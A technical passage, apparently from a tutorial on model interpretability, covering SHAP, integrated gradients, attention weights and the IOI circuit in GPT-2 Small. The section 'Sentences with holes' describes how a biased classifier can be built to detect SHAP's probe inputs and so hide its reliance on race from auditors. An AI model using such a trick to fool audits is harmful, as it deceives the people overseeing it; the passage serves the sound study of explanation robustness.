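In the three-word game all the weights are equal, and one can solve the regression by hand. "Mary" alone scores 1, and adding it to the two "John"s raises the score by 5, from −2 to 3. The average of 1 and 5 is 3. The same calculation gives 0 for the first "John" and 1.5 for the second. These averages add up to 4.5, which is 1.5 more than the score with all three words, so the regression subtracts 0.5 from each. The results are the Shapley values: 2.5 for "Mary", −0.5 for the first "John" and 1 for the second.

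With 14 words, a subset containing a single word has 924 times the weight of one containing seven. Very small and nearly complete subsets tell us the most about individual words, so it helps to sample them first. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy on decision trees. Even so, they used 50,000 samples to explain a picture of a handwritten digit.

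Deep SHAP avoids evaluating subsets of the whole input by computing Shapley values for each small component of the network and passing them backwards with DeepLIFT's rules. As with DeepLIFT, the result can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three numbers at 1 and a reference of 0. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, they get a quarter each and $x_3$ gets a half. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the half. The Shapley value for the whole function gives each a third. This dependence on arrangement is a serious drawback for transformers, the networks behind GPT-2 and other current language models, because attention multiplies weights by the values that a head reads. Lundberg and Lee list linear parts, max pooling and activations with one input as components they can solve exactly, but not that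 multiplication or softmax.

GradientSHAP draws a random reference $x'$ and a random point on the line from it to the input, multiplies the gradient there by the distance between the two, and averages over many draws:

$$\phi_i = E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

*FRInGe* calls this method expected gradients. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that references are hard to find for text. Shuffling a DNA sequence gives a neutral reference, but a shuffled sentence may not be grammatical. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also square the 768 numbers for each word before adding them up, which loses the sign of the score.

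### Integrated gradients as Shapley values for tiny steps

Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP don't converge to the same answer, however many samples they use. For example, for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from the previous section, integrated gradients give $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 3)$, while Shapley values give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each number's increase into small steps and treating every step as a separate player. With one step each, $x_2$ gets half the credit. If $x_1$ instead rises in two steps of 0.5 and $x_2$ in two steps of 1.5, in random order, the first step of $x_2$ takes it above $x_1$'s final value, so $x_2$ gets credit only if $x_1$ has moved before it. Its average share falls to a third. With three steps each it falls to a quarter, and as the steps get smaller it goes to zero, because the two numbers then rise almost in parallel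 and $x_1$ is nearly always the one limiting the output. That limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to share the cost of goods that come in continuous amounts, and it is the same as integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values share some axioms, but each also satisfies one that the other can violate. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the output is 216. Integrated gradients give scores of 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, which requires that raising an input never lowers its score if the function never falls as that input rises.

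Neither axiom determines which method suits language better. A word is either in a sentence or not, which favours Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that integrated gradients suit images better, because they use dimmer versions of the image, while Shapley values replace some of its pixels with black.

### Sentences with holes

The words that SHAP keeps in its partial inputs rarely form a sentence. Keeping half of the example's tokens might leave "When John the, gave drink to", and a model's response to that may reveal little about how it handles the full text.

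In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how to exploit this. They took a classifier that predicted reoffending only from a defendant's race and trained a second model to recognise the artificial inputs that SHAP creates. The combined system used race for real defendants and a harmless feature for artificial ones. Its decisions about real defendants were as biased as the original classifier's, but its SHAP explanations looked innocuous.

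One remedy is to use only realistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that the resulting scores are the same for any two models that agree on real data, so changing a model's behaviour only on artificial inputs can't affect them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) trains a classifier to identify realistic inputs and ignores the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) tests JBshap, a value function designed to resist manipulation. When the researchers retrained a biased income classifier to hide its use of sex while keeping over 99% of its predictions the same, JBshap's score for sex fell only slightly.

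These experiments use tables with a modest number of columns. In a sentence, almost every subset of words is unrealistic, so a rule that excludes unrealistic inputs leaves little to average. Filling the gaps with plausible words brings back the problem with "Hong Kong". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this choice a catch-22. Language models read many fragments and typos in training, so they may handle gaps better than a classifier handles an unrealistic defendant record. But the scores can go wrong even if no one built the model to fool SHAP, because SHAP averages over the model's responses to unfamiliar text.

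### Who counts as a player?

Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant feature changes the other features' scores under the conditional definition. Suppose word A alone gives an output of 1, B alone gives 0, and together they give 3. Their Shapley values are 2 and 1. Now add C, which appears exactly when B does. A's score rises to 2.33, while B and C get 0.33 each. Their combined score is 0.67, down from the 1 that B had before, although the model's output hasn't changed on any real text. In an audit for discrimination, B might be a person's ethnicity and C a postcode that perfectly predicts it, and the result would depend on whether the auditor included both as features.

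Tokenisation causes a related problem. If the tokeniser splits the word B into two pieces, each useless without the other, A's score drops from 2 to 1.67 and the pieces share 1.33. SHAP therefore doesn't score a long name that Llama splits into four tokens on the same basis as a one-token name. Treating whole words as players fixes this. Redundancy has no such simple fix. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to count only orders in which causes join before their effects, which gives redundant effects no credit, but this requires knowing what causes what.

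### When the average hides the answer

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when features are independent. If a model multiplies its inputs and each input averages zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whether its value is 100 or 0.01. The equal split makes sense as a description of what happens when an input is removed, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero, but it is useless for deciding which input to change.

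Scores can also mislead people about how to change an input. Kumar and colleagues take a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the input's score is +2. The output is already at its maximum, so raising $x$ would lower it, but the person might read the positive score as a reason to raise $x$. SHAP compares the actual input with a typical one and isn't meant to give advice, though people often use it for that.

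Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a more basic complaint: even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1:

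| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. Yet for the input $(1, 1)$, if all four rows are equally likely, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 0.25. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel and $x_1$ scores 0.

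Létoffé and colleagues blame the choice of $v$, not the Shapley value itself. They propose setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. With this choice, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. They also tried a simpler fix, running the ordinary SHAP software on whether the prediction stays the same instead of on the model's output. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the fixed version did so in none.

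The guarantee takes a lot of computation to check. Létoffé and colleagues prove that their scores are NP-hard to compute for some types of classifier on which ordinary SHAP scores take only polynomial time. For a language model, one would have to rule out every possible way of filling the gaps. The original scores also correctly measure how much each feature shifts the expected output. Integrated gradients can have the same problem as SHAP. The simplest smooth function through the four rows is $-0.5 + 1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ give $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 1.

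### Can one number per word describe a transformer?

Removing a word with a score of 2.5 may not lower the output by 2.5, although people often read the score that way. In the three-word game, the scores of "Mary" and the second "John" add up to 3.5, but the output with only those two words is 2. The scores of the two Johns add up to 0.5, but the output without "Mary" is −2.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that this mismatch is built into transformers. If a text contains only the word "perfect", repeated several times, the output of a model that adds up a weight for each word rises with every repetition. But attention weights sum to one, so a head that reads five identical tokens averages five copies of the same list of numbers and produces the same output as it would for one. They prove that, apart from trivial cases,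 no transformer of this kind can represent an additive model, however many layers it has.

The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to each token, which could reveal the length of the text. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained unmodified transformers on artificial texts whose correct output was a sum of word weights. When the text was only the word "perfect" repeated, the outputs stayed almost constant regardless of the number of repetitions.

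They propose giving each token two scores in a method called SLALOM. A token's value $v_i$ is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance $s_i$ determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

$$F = \sum_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\, v_i.$$

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

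SHAP doesn't assume that the model is additive, however. It divides one output exactly among the words, even if the scores predict other outputs badly. The scores can still rank words well. Leemann and colleagues also deleted words from film reviews according to their scores. On their measure, where lower is better, SHAP averaged 0.032 over three models, level with the best version of SLALOM, while integrated gradients averaged 0.502. The test favours SHAP somewhat, since SHAP also computes its scores by removing words. But the gap between SHAP and integrated gradients is very large, and on GPT-2 SHAP did better than every version of SLALOM.

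### Long prompts

A prompt may contain thousands of words, too many for any of the sampling methods to score individually. The easiest way to reduce the computation is to score larger pieces of text. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) scores whole passages and samples the orders in which they are added, so 20 passages and 100 orders take about 2,000 forward passes, compared with about a million for an exact calculation. *TracLLM* (2025) scores groups of texts, keeps the highest-scoring groups and divides them further. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions about how the texts combine, any group containing a text that matters has a positive Shapley value, so the search won't discard it if it keeps enough groups.

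*llmSHAP* (2025) compares other shortcuts. Storing the model's answer for each subset preserves Shapley's guarantees. Computing scores within a window that slides along the prompt is an approximation that "changes the game itself", so the guarantees no longer apply to the prompt as a whole.

*TokenShapley* (2025) calculates exact Shapley values for individual tokens without sampling, and reports accuracy gains of 11–23% on two datasets for tracing statements to their sources. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that the method compares the model's internal representation of each word it writes with those of the words in the prompt. The exact values therefore measure how similar a prompt word is to the words the model writes, which may not match how much the answer would change without that prompt word.

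*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates leave-one-out effects for all the passages at once instead of Shapley values. Even measuring these effects directly takes only one run per passage plus one on the full prompt. But this tests each passage only with all the others present. In the three-word game, that test makes the first "John" look like evidence for "Mary", although its Shapley value counts it as evidence against her.

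## Can scores that satisfy the axioms still mislead?

People use integrated gradients and SHAP scores to judge how a model's output would change if its input changed. For example, researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this case and proves that such inferences are unsafe in general.

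### Three models with the same score

Take three invented models with a single input, which is 1 in the actual input and 0 in the reference. Straight lines join the outputs listed here:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Raising the input slightly above 1 increases A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's. Yet completeness requires a score of 1 for all three, because each output goes from 0 to 1. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. A model that matches A between 0.8 and 1.2 but outputs −5 at 0 gets a score of 6.

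Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. They assume that the method is complete and that it satisfies a weak form of linearity: if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary in some neighbourhood of its actual value, and at least part of the reference distribution lies outside that neighbourhood.
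- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any function made of straight pieces. Linear models are too simple to satisfy this assumption, and on them the scores do reveal the model's behaviour.

The proof starts by choosing a behaviour near the input, such as a rising output, and any score at all. It then builds a model that adds up separate functions $f_j$ of each feature. By linearity, only $f_j$ affects the score of feature $j$, and by completeness that score is

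$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value in a randomly drawn reference. The chosen behaviour fixes the first term. But the slope of $f_j$ outside the neighbourhood is still free, and changing it changes the second term, so some slope produces the chosen score. Repeating this for a falling output gives a second model with the same score and the opposite behaviour.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Their rule has some chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and some chance on the falling model where it does worst. The theorem shows that these two chances can't add up to more than 1, which is the sense in which the rule is "no better than random guessing". Flipping a coin already reaches 1 (0.5 plus 0.5), as does always answering "rising" (1 plus 0).

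This is a worst case over all the models in the class, so it doesn't mean that scores are wrong half the time on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks separately, using ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients did much better, and so did LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input. On images, no method did much better than guessing. They didn't test language models.

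The plain gradient gives the effect of a small enough change in the input, more or less by definition. It gave the wrong answer in the saturation example because the question was how much the input's change from the reference had contributed to the output. Which method is better depends on which of these one wants to know.

The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, such as the numbers in an embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Strictly, it doesn't cover inputs with only two values, such as a word that is either present or absent or an eligibility rule that is either on or off. But a word can also be replaced by thousands of others, and a score for "Mary" measured against a blank doesn't show what the model would do with "Anna" instead.

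### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a way out, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, for instance, one can try $n$ random values of that feature within a distance $\delta$ and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

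$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. When ten features can all vary at once, detecting it 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries therefore work best for narrow questions.

Some questions about a sentence are narrow enough to answer with one forward pass, such as whether GPT-2 Small would still prefer "Mary" if the second "John" were "Alice".

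Queries that blank out words are less reliable. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the words of a film review in order of their integrated gradients. Masking three words, including "beautiful" and "solemn", lowered the classifier's probability that the review was positive from 99% to 72%. The probability rose back to 95% when only "words" was left of the phrase. They found that heavily masked texts produce internal representations unlike those of the training data, and they think this causes the erratic behaviour. Swapping one name for another largely avoids the problem, since the result is still an ordinary sentence.

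### Scrambling the model

Scores that stay the same when a model's local behaviour changes might also stay the same when the model loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each layer, they recomputed the scores and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels.

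When the weights were randomised, plain gradients changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards, hardly changed, and the same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any trained model.

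Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a picture of a bird, the bird was still visible in the scores after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original scores dropped to zero almost at once. The resemblance comes from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula. With a black reference, this factor is the image itself, so even random gradients produce something that looks like the image.

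Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, their reply to an earlier version of this work, found a further problem with the comparison. In images of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, so they score zero against a black reference whatever the network does. These shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. Without those pixels, and still ignoring signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got the same result when they multiplied the same image by two unrelated lists of random numbers and compared the products. Sundararajan, who helped invent integrated gradients, and Taly add that this shows only that the test had not proved the scores untrustworthy, not that the scores can be trusted.

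The problem seems much smaller for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). After randomisation, the typical similarity between old and new integrated gradients was close to zero. An embedding has no visible shape for the multiplier to copy, and the multiplier's remaining effect tends to cancel out when the scores for a word's dimensions are added up. Averages over only ten texts are thin evidence, but they suggest that the apparent failure on images doesn't carry over to language models.

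Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also question the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that if an image contains only one object, a random network may respond to that object too, so similar scores for the trained and random networks could both be correct. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different scores for the trained and random networks. So the method failed the original test at least partly because of the task.

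A useless method can also pass these randomisation checks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise does extremely well, because two unrelated noise patterns don't resemble each other. A faithful method's scores should change only as much as the model does. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and skip connections carry values past a scrambled layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of an image classifier with skip connections, its outputs remained correlated with the originals. Transformers also have skip connections, so the right scores for a partly scrambled GPT-2 might still resemble the originals.

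Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation predicted these effects better than integrated gradients and plain gradients, even though it did worse on the randomisation test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) therefore keeps the randomisation test but drops the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. Scores that pass depend on what the model has learned, but they could still describe it wrongly.

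### Scores against interventions in GPT-2 Small

Changing a model's internal values and measuring what happens is a more direct check. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) did this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original numbers as accurately as it can. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, unlike single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder in this study turned the 768 numbers at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features.

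The texts were single-sentence film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset for sentiment classification. Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained two probes, which are small classifiers that predict whether a review is positive from the features at its last token. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, was right 74% of the time. The main comparison used 116 features that had nonzero weights in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews.

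They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a one-step gradient method to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output, and averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews. To measure a feature's actual effect, they increased its activation at layer 7 and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They subtracted the error that the autoencoder introduces even when nobody changes a feature.

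These are the rank correlations between scores and effects. The importance correlations ignore signs, while the direction correlations measure whether the score predicts which way the logit difference moves. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
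| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small network | One-step gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Linear | All three methods (identical) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |

With a correlation of 0.28, the ranking by score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used random samples of 20 features instead, none of 150 tests remained significant, though 20 features are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

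The failure on direction is weaker evidence than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in 100 reference reviews. Averaging this score over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset gives the weight times the difference between two estimates of the same average. That difference is sampling error, so the sign of the averaged score is close to random. SHAP scores for the small network also average to about zero, because swapping an input with its reference reverses the sign of every score.

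Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem. In 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed removed one feature at a time and compared the effects with that review's own SHAP scores. Among active features, the correlation for direction was positive but weak, at 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with the small network.

The linear probe's own weights predicted direction best, and Bilodeau and colleagues' argument helps explain why. A weight measures how the probe's output changes when a feature increases, and the experiment increased features. If a feature with a positive weight is less active than average, its SHAP score is negative, even though increasing it would raise the output.

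### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. They added "it was" plus a sentiment word to 100 neutral sentences, and deleted the only sentiment word from another 100 sentences. They then used AUROC to measure whether features whose activation had changed got higher scores than those whose activation had not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature outscores a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

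SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features slightly, none of them enough to detect. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

But the experiment can't separate this from the effect of position. The inserted word always came just before the final full stop, where the probe reads its features, while the deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. Averaged scores also did as well on insertions as scores for the individual sentence, perhaps because every insertion used the same clause and so changed similar features.

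### Explaining a probe but changing the language model

The scores explain the probe, but the interventions measure GPT-2's preference between two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because researchers who score features usually want to learn about the language model. However, a probe can use information that GPT-2 contains but doesn't use itself. A feature might indicate that a review is negative without affecting whether GPT-2 would write "awful" next. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would then predict GPT-2's behaviour badly.

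The word preference is also a noisy measure of sentiment, since it moved in the expected direction for only 70% of inserted words and 77% of deleted words.

The results therefore show that the features scored highest through a probe don't necessarily drive the language model. They don't show that SHAP or integrated gradients misdescribed the function they were applied to. Testing the methods themselves would require scoring the model's own output and intervening on that same output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses integrated gradients in this way, on both attention heads and autoencoder features.

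### When methods agree

For the small-network probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and the one-step gradient, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and the one-step gradient. Someone with only these numbers might have concluded that the methods had found the important features.

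But the methods have a lot in common. All three explained the same probe and compared each feature with the same 100 reviews. Integrated gradients and the one-step gradient also multiply by the same difference from the reference. On the linear probe, all three reduce to the same formula, so they agree perfectly, and would do so even if the probe had nothing to do with how GPT-2 works. Checking for agreement can reveal programming errors and show whether a result depends on which of these formulas one uses, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the methods share, such as an unsuitable reference or the wrong function to explain.

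Methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six of them on four datasets and finds frequent disagreement, with no established way for practitioners to resolve it. *Order in the Court* (2021) finds especially low agreement on transformers and argues against grading methods by their rank correlation with each other unless the true ranking is known. Low agreement doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong. In the three-word game, SHAP and leave-one-out gave the first "John" opposite signs, and both were correct answers to different questions.

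Even a perfectly faithful method can rank features differently for equally good models. If two features are strongly correlated, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in that case no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. Different rankings for retrained models may therefore reflect a real difference in the features they use. It is also hard to decide which method is right by measuring faithfulness, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

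Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are likely to make different mistakes. If integrated gradients give the second "John" a high score, a matching SHAP score adds little evidence when both methods use the same blank reference. If replacing that "John" with "Alice" weakens the model's preference for "Mary", that adds more evidence, because the test uses neither gradients nor a blank.

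## How is an attention-head circuit found, and what does it leave out?

Researchers used attention weights as explanations before anyone had traced a circuit of heads. A model with attention already computes a weight for every position, so a heatmap of the weights requires no extra computation, and it appears to show what the model relied on. Two papers from 2019 reach different conclusions about whether it does.

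### Are attention weights explanations?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and produce a running summary at each position. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these summaries, which the model used to compute its answer.

"Attention is not Explanation" first ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with those from gradients and from leaving out one word at a time. It used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations for one of the two classes were only 0.07 and 0.06.

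When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.67 on IMDB and 0.79 on the same class of posts. This suggests that the mismatch arises because a recurrent network's summary at the word "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight there needn't mean that "waste" mattered. The problem should be worse in GPT-2 Small, where a head in layer 9 reads from positions whose information nine earlier layers have already mixed (layers and heads count from 0).

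Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights to see whether the model's output changed. One model attended strongly to "waste" in a review and gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. Moving the attention to "was" left the probability at 1%, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.6 percentage points. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the output almost the same, and often found weights that were nearly as different as possible. Hospital records of diabetic patients were an exception, because a few words probably decide the answer there, and moving attention away from them changed it.

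Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing, although the objection to rank correlations in *Order in the Court* applies to these correlations too. They objected to the swapped weights for two reasons. First, a trained part of the network computes attention, so weights that a researcher picks separately for each text may be ones that no trained model would produce. Second, an average IMDB review has 179 words, so 179 weights feed into a single output, and probably more than one set of weights gives that output.

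For a fairer test, they trained whole new models to match the original's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. On IMDB, one such model predicted as well as the original, although its attention differed by more than half the maximum possible amount on average. But the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately.

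Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed different sets of weights to a simple model that reads every word in isolation, to find out whether the weights pick out informative words. These are its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
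| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was more useful to the simple model than weights it learned itself, so it contains information about which words matter. On film reviews, the alternative attention was less useful than equal weights, yet a model with that attention had made the same predictions. The weights therefore can't show that a model reached its answer because of the words it attended to. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that earlier work had left this causal question largely unanswered.

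Answering it requires an intervention. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes one by Serrano and Smith, who removed tokens to see how quickly the model's decision flipped. Attention combined with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little the weights alone may reveal. It compares cases where a language model obeys an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it disobeys. When the word was a very likely answer, its mention in the instruction got 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it disobeyed. These figures are averages over all heads, so a few decisive heads could have behaved differently without changing them much.

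Wang and colleagues cite *Attention is not Explanation* as a warning that explanations can mislead. They used interventions to find the heads, formed hypotheses about what each head does from its attention weights, and tested those hypotheses with interventions.

### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

To follow their search, one needs to know how a head chooses where to look. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, separate this choice from what the head passes on. The head computes a query at its own position $i$ and a key at every position $j$ it can read, and gives more attention to keys that match the query:

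$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed after training, and $d$ is the length of the query, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. The head then collects values, the information it passes on, from the positions it attends to. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

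Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a contrasting one from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Ordinary activation patching between the two sentences measures everything a head does, including its effects through later heads. Path patching, which they introduced, isolates the route from one head to a chosen receiver, such as the final output or another head's query:

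1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the contrasting sentence. The feed-forward networks recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, giving the receiver the saved value and letting everything after it recompute.
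5. Record how far the logit difference has moved.

Since the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only directly or through feed-forward networks.

The search began at the output. Patching three heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching two others (L10H7 and L11H10) raised it. The first three put 59% of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary" in the example, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, Wang and colleagues took the numbers at a name's position after the first feed-forward network, multiplied them by the head's $W_{OV}$ and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name-mover heads. The other two passed the same test with the sign reversed, so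 they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name-mover heads protect the model from confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so these heads normally keep that attention off the subject of the sentence. They were named S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. The four heads put about half of their own attention on the second "John".

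Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", "went", because previous-token heads have stored there the information that "John" came just before. Induction heads normally continue a repeated pattern, so after a second "John" they would promote "went". In this circuit, their output instead marks where the name occurred earlier. There is less evidence for these roles because Wang and colleagues lacked the time to run some checks.

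They finally removed all three name movers at once to see if they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, which means that a head's score can understate what it is able to do. They added eight of these backup name movers, bringing the total to 26:

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
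| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Finds the first "John" and signals a repeat |
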